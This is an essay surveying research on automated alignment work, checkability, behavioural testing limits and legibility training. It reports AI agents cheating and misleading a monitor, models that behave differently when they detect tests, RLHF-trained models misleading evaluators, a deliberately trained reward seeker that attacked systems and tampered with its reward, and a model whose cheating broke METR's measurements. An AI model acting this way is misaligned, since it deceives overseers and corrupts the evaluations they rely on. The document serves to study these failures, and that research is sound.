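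Griffin argues that automation may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities researchers can safely find out whether their work has succeeded. He isn't claiming that automating capabilities research is safe, since it could easily produce a misaligned AI. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised the same concern, noting that companies can measure capabilities by revenue and can try again after a failure. Carlsmith basically agreed, and considers it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. He concludes that people also need to restrain capabilities development.

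How serious this is depends on how much developers can learn about much more capable systems from today's safe experiments. If each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can first test their methods on a very similar system. If capabilities jump, the last safe test may have involved a very different system. A commenter on Griffin's note was encouraged that progress so far has been rapid but continuous.

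### Ten faults that AI learned to fix

In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten common faults in small open models, one at a time.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper explaining it. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods. They had to write each paper before seeing any results, which stopped them from inventing an explanation afterwards and let people follow what they had tried.

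A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a method raised a model's honesty from 60% of questions to 90%, it gained 30 of the 40 points available and scored 75%. For each fault, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is lower when progress is uneven. Scores of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

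| Fault | What the model does wrong | Possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
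| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Gives confident answers to questions it can't answer | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures come from the benchmarks on which the agents were trying to improve scores, so they may overstate how well the methods work. But the best methods also reduced all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations, where another AI tried to provoke the fault, the methods helped in almost every case.

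Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. In another test, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

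Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have done better. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods and people refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher about $150, so this arrangement looks attractive even if the agents' ideas are only fairly good.

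The checks had the usual gaps. One was meant to reject any method that made the model less capable, but it could detect only large losses. The models became worse at following precise instructions after each of the ten reported methods, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of the faults. The check passed all ten methods because it couldn't rule out that the drops were due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the study was exposed to the shared blind spots that concern Bowkis and colleagues, and the true number of cheating attempts could be higher.

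In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This is close to the plan in which each AI helps align its successor. The trained model scored 65% on an automated test for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the trained model's score on that test, which covers only those ten faults, so the comparison doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally aligned overall.

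Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure them. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks that are hard to supervise, and explain that in their own study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This applies the checkability rule to the choice of research topics. It made the study safer and its results easier to trust, but the results don't show how AI would do on the topics left out. People also had to decide that a given benchmark measures deception, and that judgment can't be checked with the benchmark itself. Chen and colleagues admit that their benchmarks only approximate misalignment in actual use, and that some faults have no benchmark because they are rare or nobody has noticed them yet.

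### Leike's optimism

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, published an essay called *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error were lying and cheating in tests. By the end of the year, Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Fairly simple changes to the training data had reduced some serious problems to almost nothing.

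Some models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, which could make such results misleading. Leike thinks this affected them only slightly. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. He also acknowledges that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models write.

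Leike thinks researchers only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. In his view, they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects that he could judge such a model's work, because it would be at a human level in a field he and his colleagues know. Many areas of alignment research now have a measure of progress. For example, researchers can train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, and measure how much of the difference in ability the strong model recovers.

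He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. But he thinks there are ways around this. An AI with poor judgement about which experiments are worth running can run far more of them, and people can pick out the interesting results and have the AI repeat those experiments many times. Repetition would catch flukes, but not an experiment that reliably measures the wrong thing, as in Wentworth's neurotransmitter example.

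Leike's claim that experts can judge human-level work is the strongest part of his case. Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI has to believe that people could also recognise a solution. Carlsmith finds a gap in this argument, because researchers usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do good work and may not have the same evidence about an AI. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose standard a human-level AI should meet.

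### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI research questions without a score to improve, and the results were much worse. They found two teams that had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but hadn't yet made them public. The researchers gave each paper's main question to an agent, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The human teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any submission to the conference.

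They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and experiments without help, and their early ideas were close to those of the human teams. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both agents finished with more than half the money unspent.

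The agents also had AI reviewers, which always gave negative verdicts and identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They had the time and money to fix the problems, but they didn't find a better way to answer the question.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for this to have mattered, and have released material so that others can judge. They repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better.

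The same model beat experienced researchers' ideas in one study and failed to write an acceptable paper in the other. The studies differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that the successful agents got a reliable score after every attempt, while the unsuccessful ones had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. Making that decision is much of what alignment research requires when no benchmark exists.

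The rejections partly support the checkability rule, because both reviewers easily recognised bad research on an open-ended question and were confident in their verdicts. But they were experts who had spent months on the same question, and the papers weren't good enough to fool anyone. Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Alignment research that had only passed that kind of review would be weak evidence that a superintelligence was safe.

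### Clients who don't know what to ask for

Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to automated alignment research is the people who commission it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he recalls a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to follow him. According to Wentworth, people who don't understand alignment would be in the same position, because they wouldn't know which questions to ask the AI and couldn't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud.

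In his example, someone asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan, and the model outputs "yes." A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, only a process that predicts what text usually follows such a question. Their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the model is only continuing a text, so its answer isn't an assessment of the plan.

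Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this but to have the same result. The clients fail without knowing it, so they can't improve by trial and error.

The commenter Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument "proves way too much", since people routinely succeed in delegating work they couldn't do themselves. Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone alone, but Apple sells iPhones that work. Wentworth answered that delegation usually goes well only when the client could have done each part of the job or is buying a fairly standard product. He gave the example of his uncle, who works in the septic business and hired someone to write a custom app to track customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but according to Wentworth he still couldn't tell which programmers were competent.

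DirectedEvolution, another commenter, argued that clients can manage without expertise if they can easily see whether the finished product works. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a moon rocket, but he could have offered a reward to anyone who landed astronauts on the moon and brought them back. This is a good answer for moon rockets and apps, but nobody can safely watch a superintelligence to see if it works, for the reasons Griffin gives. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment lacks a reliable test of success, and concluded that it hardly matters whether humans or AI do the research, since people couldn't trust a solution from either.

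Wentworth replied that people can learn. If they can't check a piece of alignment research today, they may be able to after studying the problem for a few more years, and even partial understanding makes them more likely to notice a mistake. He therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI to get better at it first, concentrating on the difficulties that smarter-than-human systems would create. This fits the checkability rule well, because the more people can check, the more work they can accept from AI under the rule.

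Learning to judge alignment research also takes time. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen during a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper disputes their assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. But if the forecasters are right about the timing, the people who have to judge that work will need to learn most of what they know before the period begins.

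## How a misaligned system can produce legible outputs

Suppose two bookkeepers keep equally clear accounts. Every entry has a date, a plain description and a receipt, and the owner can understand each one and check it against the bank statement. One bookkeeper works this way because she wants the owner to understand the business. The other does it because an owner who is satisfied with the books won't look for a second bank account that they leave out. The owner can confirm that the entries are correct, but can't tell from the books which bookkeeper wrote them.

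The legibility of an AI system's outputs depends only on the outputs and their reader, so systems with different goals can both write legibly. One system's goal might be for people to understand it, while another's might be to gain the extra work and access that people give to systems they understand.

Legibility still has some value against a hostile system. False claims are easier to find in clear prose, so a system that wants to avoid detection has to keep every claim in its outputs true. But legible outputs don't make the system honest, and they don't show reviewers what it has left out.

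### Saying what is true, or what passes

Christiano contrasts honesty with the instrumental policy of telling trainers whatever they will believe. Suppose developers train a model that predicts Alice's behaviour to answer questions such as "Is Alice happy?" An honest model would report what it has worked out about her state of mind, whereas a model following the instrumental policy would work out which answer will get the best score and give that.

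The two models usually give the same answer, but not always.

| Alice's situation | Honest answer | Answer that scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, and looks happy | Happy | Happy |
| Unhappy, and looks unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy |
| Unhappy, but looks happy | Unhappy | Happy |

When Alice is smiling through her misery, the developers mark the honest answer as a mistake and train the model not to give it.

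The instrumental policy never scores worse than honesty. Let L(x, y) be the developers' penalty for answer y to question x. The instrumental policy gives whichever y has the lowest penalty. It could always choose the honest model's answer, h(x), so its penalty is at most L(x, h(x)) on every question, and its total over many questions is also no higher than the honest model's. Extra checks don't change this. If the developers start to penalise inconsistent answers, that penalty becomes part of L, and the instrumental policy picks answers that are consistent as well.

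The argument assumes the model knows how its developers will score each answer. A weak model would often guess wrong and might do worse than an honest one, but Christiano expects a model of roughly human ability to know enough. If the developers scored so carefully that honest answers always did best, the two policies would score equally well, and scoring would give the developers little control over which one they got.

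Nobody knows which policy training would produce. Christiano worries that the instrumental policy is simpler to learn, because it needs only one substitution, whereas an honest model needs a way to translate everything it knows about Alice into words. But the instrumental policy takes more computation, since the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. Christiano doesn't see how developers could exploit this difference without making their models less competitive.

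The instrumental policy is harmless on questions whose answers can be reliably checked. If a user asks for the factors of 8,051, the correct answer scores best. The danger is that after a model has answered thousands of such questions correctly, people will conclude that it will be just as truthful about Alice.

### What behaviour can reveal

Yudkowsky argues more broadly, in his essay *AGI Ruin* for MIRI, the institute he co-founded, that people can't use behaviour to establish "facts about an AI which that AI might want to deceive you about" (point 31). He reasons that a "strategically aware" AI, roughly one that understands its own situation and how people will react to what it does, can choose outputs that mislead people about itself, and can even hide this awareness. He also argues that developers can train a system on the behaviour they observe, but know no general way to put a particular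 goal inside it or to verify that the goal is there.

Point 31 seems right that a capable enough AI can hide a skill, but an AI can't fake a skill against a sound check. An AI that factors a six-hundred-digit number has shown that it can factor numbers of that size, while one that fails may lack the skill or be concealing it. Behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what an AI can do, but not a maximum. Developers also learn much more about an AI's aims when it steals a password during a test than when it doesn't.

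Carlsmith accepts that behavioural study alone would struggle to identify a good enough schemer, because schemers try to behave exactly as safe systems would. But he is hopeful about behavioural study in general. People already judge one another mostly by behaviour, and he is quite confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though this has never been tested. Researchers can study an AI far more thoroughly than a person, by trying a huge range of prompts, changing one detail at a time, and repeating everything after each change to the training. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse a chance to take over the world.

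The comparison with a friend is reasonable but limited, because nobody trained the friend for years by rewarding whatever looked friendly. People also know a great deal about how friendships usually turn out, but have no such experience with AI systems that could take over the world.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry into a theorem. A hypothesis θ about an AI specifies how the AI would behave in every possible interaction. Evaluators observe only the interactions that their test includes. The AI may also notice some cue z that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of the questions. The theorem makes three assumptions:

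1. The evaluators observe behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The AI's behaviour may depend on the cue.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour outside it.

It follows that no test limited to those interactions can determine whether θ or θ′ is true.

The proof compares the probability of each transcript under the two hypotheses. For a given cue, a transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of each question and each answer. Averaging over the cues gives the overall probability. The evaluators' questions depend only on the transcript so far, not on which hypothesis is true. By the third assumption, the AI's answers during the test don't depend on which hypothesis is true either. So each transcript has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does any verdict based on the transcripts,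 however many times the evaluators repeat the test.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in tests but are there only half the time in later use. One agent is always careful to avoid the lava, while another minimizes its steps and is careful only when it sees guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In later use, the figures were 0.024% and 48.381%, so the conditional agent must have failed almost every time the guardrails were missing.

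An agent that had merely learned to use the guardrails as a guide would also pass the tests and then fail, without any wish to take shortcuts. The theorem treats this agent and a cunning one alike because evaluators who see only the tests can't tell them apart.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because a test can't separate two systems that behave identically in it. The theorem also applies to people, including Carlsmith's best friend. It rules out certainty, but it doesn't show how likely hidden misalignment is. Suppose a developer has 100 systems, of which 60 are aligned, 30 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only outside tests. Testing removes the 30, which raises the aligned share from 60% to 86%, but further testing of the same kind will never remove the other 10. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour is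 a sign of deception.

Training can easily teach a model to switch its output when it is told it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using only about 1,500 examples and ordinary training methods. The model learned to output one label when told it was under evaluation and a different label when told it was in use, and it chose the right label every time on new prompts. Santos-Grueiro offers this result as a reply to the objection that training favours simple solutions and is therefore unlikely to produce such a switch. However, the training rewarded the switch directly, so the result is weak evidence that a developer would get one by accident.

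The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions in 2,880 cases, the model gave the intended label in only 459 and neither label in about two thirds. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that a good test result may not hold even in very similar conditions. The result also suggests that evaluators who varied their wording would soon have noticed something odd about this model, but a more capable model would probably recognise an evaluation however they worded it.

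### Checking everything and checking a sample

Checking every output is often impractical, so people check some and draw conclusions about the rest. If 1,000 randomly chosen outputs all pass a sound check, the share of bad outputs among the rest is probably small, but it may not be zero.

Let p be the share of outputs that would fail. The probability that 1,000 random outputs all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. If all 1,000 pass, the evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, which still allows around 3,000 failures in a million outputs. After n checks with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

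A limit of 3,000 in a million may be good enough for typing mistakes, but it offers little reassurance if one output can do serious damage. If exactly one of a million outputs is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it, and evaluators would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

The calculation also assumes that checked and unchecked outputs come from the same process, which may be false if the system can tell when someone is checking. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much the system's behaviour can differ as a result. If tests and real use are equally likely, and the system's surroundings give it I nats (natural units) of information about which one it is in, the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two by at most √(2I), which is zero when the surroundings give no information.

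A system can pass every test and still misbehave in real use with very little information about which tasks are tests. Suppose a hint lets a system guess correctly 55% of the time, which amounts to about 0.007 bits, or an I of 0.005. The formula limits the difference between its rates of misbehavior in tests and in real tasks to 10 percentage points. A system that misbehaved whenever it guessed that it wasn't in a test would reach that limit, but it would also misbehave in 45% of tests, and evaluators would soon catch it. A hostile system would do better with a rare but reliable sign that a task is real. If one real task in a hundred had some feature that no test ever had, the system could misbehave on those tasks alone. It would pass every test and still fail 10,000 times in a million real tasks. On average, this sign carries only about 0.005 bits, less than the hint in the first example.

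Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing which outputs to check after the system has finished the work, much as tax inspectors choose which returns to audit after people have filed them. A system can't treat the checked outputs differently if nobody has yet decided which ones they are. If the check is sound, the 0.3% limit then holds for that batch, but not for the next one, when the stakes may be higher. An audit may also come too late if people have already used the outputs.

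A developer who wants a guarantee covering every possible input faces a harder problem. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, gives the example of systems that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some hidden threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on numbers between those two, so a thousand tests elsewhere won't tell them apart. A single test at 0.05 would, but the tester has to know to look there. In a large neural network, the number of places where two systems might differ grows far faster than anyone can test.

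### Training for approval

Yudkowsky argues in the same MIRI essay that people who rate AI outputs make predictable mistakes, and that a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will learn the mistakes too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings, build an automatic scorer that imitates them, and train a model to get high scores from it.

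Wen and colleagues used two seven-billion-parameter models, very weak by today's standards. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. The researchers knew the right answers because several people had settled the reading questions without a time limit, and each coding problem came with an average of about 34 tests.

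The human evaluators didn't have this information. For the reading questions, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
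|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more accurate after training. When the training used ratings of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers, up from 42.9% and worse than chance. The evaluators were still trying, and the students even spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model.

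Training made the reading model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and easier to believe, but it made the other model's wrong programs harder to read. The training rewarded whatever got approval, whether that made the work clearer or less clear.

Nobody asked the models to mislead anyone, and the study contains no sign that they had hostile aims. The cause seems to have been the training score, which imitated human judgement. When Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers instead, the models' work became more accurate and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This supports the checkability rule where a sound check exists, and is a reason for caution about tasks that people must judge with only a few minutes and their own impressions.

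The study covered only two tasks, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done much better. For the programming task, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests instead, after noticing that people mostly relied on such tests. The test-based score agreed with human judgement almost as well as people agreed with each other.

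Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs by examining the model's internal activity, the kind of evidence Santos-Grueiro recommends adding to behavioural tests. Earlier researchers had used a similar method on a model with a deliberately planted fault, where it separated flawed programs from good ones almost perfectly. On the model that had learned from approval, it did little better than chance. Examining internal activity may still be the right remedy, but success on planted faults doesn't show that a detector will find faults that arise on their own.

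### A model that wanted to pass

More recent work concerns much more capable models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model of the same class as the company's Opus models on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what might happen to a developer who had put little effort into preventing cheating.

The model learned to cheat, and its bad behaviour spread well beyond the original tasks. In simulated security tests, it attacked computer systems it had no permission to touch in order to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside organisation's systems even after describing them as real. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack.

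In tests with no obvious grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They say it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that this model is misaligned.

This is close to the situation in the indistinguishability theorem, except that the model behaved worse when it thought it was being graded. Its main aim seems to have been to satisfy the grader. If the grader had rewarded legible work, the model would presumably have produced it for that reason, and not to help people understand the work.

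The researchers created this model on purpose, and all the attacks took place in simulations. They tentatively conclude that cheating during training may be one cause of recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems.

### When cheating decides the score

In June, METR (2026) had trouble measuring the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had trained for ordinary use. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same software.

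Transformer explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored this way, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised it to over 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

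None of the three methods solves the problem. If METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have managed the task honestly. If METR misses a cheating attempt, it counts it as a success and overestimates the model. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and someone who saw only which tasks the model had passed would have had no reason to doubt the highest.

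The cheating on coding tasks described in METR's post shows that a model can make an automatic check unreliable without any plan to deceive people about its motives. It doesn't show that the model has hostile aims. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

### Stated reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The objection still applies when people read these steps to check how the model thinks, because the steps are also text that the model produces. If developers reward reasoning that looks sensible, the instrumental policy is to write whatever reasoning looks most sensible to them.

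Carlsmith notes that models' written reasoning is already often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what drives their behaviour. He compares an AI agent to a company whose staff write memos about their plans. An outsider can learn a great deal from the memos if they guide the company's decisions. But if the directors decide everything over dinner and have someone write the memos afterwards, the memos may be clear without explaining any of the decisions.

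Reasoning differs from a finished answer because the model may need it to reach that answer. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down real intermediate results, or the final answer will be wrong. Carlsmith mentions two ways to test whether a model depends on its written reasoning. Researchers can change a step and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning to remove any message hidden in the exact wording. A model that passes these tests is using its written reasoning, but it may also be using something it hasn't written down.

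Today's models sometimes write revealing reasoning. When the model that Qi and colleagues trained was misbehaving, its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Reading it would have revealed much more than observing the model's behaviour in ordinary tests. This is a good reason to read models' reasoning while it remains informative. Developers may be tempted to penalise such passages, but Yudkowsky warns in the MIRI essay that this encourages both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

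### Where motives stop mattering

A defender of the checkability rule can accept all of this and reply that the rule doesn't require anyone to infer a system's motives. The indistinguishability theorem concerns people who observe some of a system's behaviour and draw conclusions about the rest, whereas someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to check an answer is judging only that answer. If every output has to pass a sound check before anyone uses it, the outputs people use will have the required property whether the system that produced them was honest, hostile or random.

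This reply is correct, and it applies to more than single answers. Agarwal proves that no procedure can certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs while being sound, complete and reasonably fast. But existing tools can quickly give sound guarantees over a limited range. Suppose a neural network sets the dose on a hospital pump. Engineers might be able to prove that the dose stays below a safe maximum for every patient weight between 40 and 150 kilograms. The proof would cover weights in that range that nobody had tried, but not a child who weighed 20 kilograms. Within the range, it would hold even if the network could recognise when it was being tested.

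The reply depends heavily on the check being sound, because checking every output gives no protection if the check can be fooled. Wen and colleagues recruited evaluators who judged every output they received and still approved up to 70% of the wrong ones. Even a sound check covers only the property it tests, and the system can still choose among the outputs that pass.

The system must also be unable to tamper with the check. Yudkowsky points out that one way to get a high reward is to deceive, corrupt or replace the people who give it. The model that Qi and colleagues trained tried to take over the grader in one of their simulations. A theorem prover may be safe from this if it runs on a separate, well-protected computer, but a test program that shares a computer with a capable agent may not be safe.

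"Every output" can include much more than what a user asked for. An AI agent that delivers one short program for sorting lists may have run hundreds of commands, downloaded files and sent messages while writing it. A proof that the program sorts correctly doesn't cover those actions. To make the agent's motives irrelevant, its users would also have to check each action or prevent the agent from taking it.

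## Making more outputs checkable, and what it costs

The checkability rule would exclude fewer outputs if sound checks existed for more of them. Researchers have trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, designed debates in which AI systems expose each other's mistakes, and proposed that people use AI whose work they can check to help them check harder work. All of these approaches put some burden on a developer, which rivals who ignore the rule avoid.

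### Training for legibility

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions that still ended in the right answer. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

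To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted an earlier idea called a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions that they already know to be right or wrong.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

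The sneaky solutions then go into the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round usually fails in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover's solution gave five times nine as 36. By the third round, the arithmetic was correct, but the solution had changed Shawna's age to five times Aliya's, which made the father 75.

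The sneaky role is meant to ensure that the verifier's check is sound. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked their verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers, and later verifiers generally took longer to fool. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions more legible to the small verifier also made them more legible to people. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to judge as those of the original model, which was much worse at maths. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

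The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Better training settings might have fixed both problems. If predictability was the cause, human evaluators could have the same problem, since a superhuman AI might be able to predict their mistakes too.

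A more basic limitation is that the researchers needed to know the right answers. The finance ministry has no collection of fifty-year economic plans labelled "good" and "ruinous" to train a verifier on. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many subjects with known answers would stay legible on subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this. They also note that some correct judgements are hard to put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but can't explain how.

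### The legibility tax

Training with the prover-verifier game kept solutions legible but produced only about half the improvement of training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the legible model's accuracy at 60% and that of the model trained only for correctness at 80%.

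The tax may arise partly because the model works out its answer in the same written steps that the verifier checks. Rough notes might be better for finding the answer, and a tidy proof for checking it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using separate models for the two, partly because training a model to make its reasoning look better might also teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a "solver" only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the "translator", to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. They rewarded the translator for a convincing rewrite only when that answer was correct. As in the original game, the translator also had a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers. Kim and Lee gave it the right answer in this role so that it could avoid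 that answer.

They tested the models on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee concede that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason in writing before writing its proof. They also didn't ask people to judge the solutions. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, which is encouraging but doesn't show that people could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

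A perfectly sound evaluator could accept at most 56.9% of the answers, and the true share depends on how many of the rewrites people could follow and confirm. The rewrite also doesn't have to reflect how the solver reached its answer, which would matter to someone reading the reasoning for signs of a hidden aim, though not to someone checking a sum.

### Why debate might reach further

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim.

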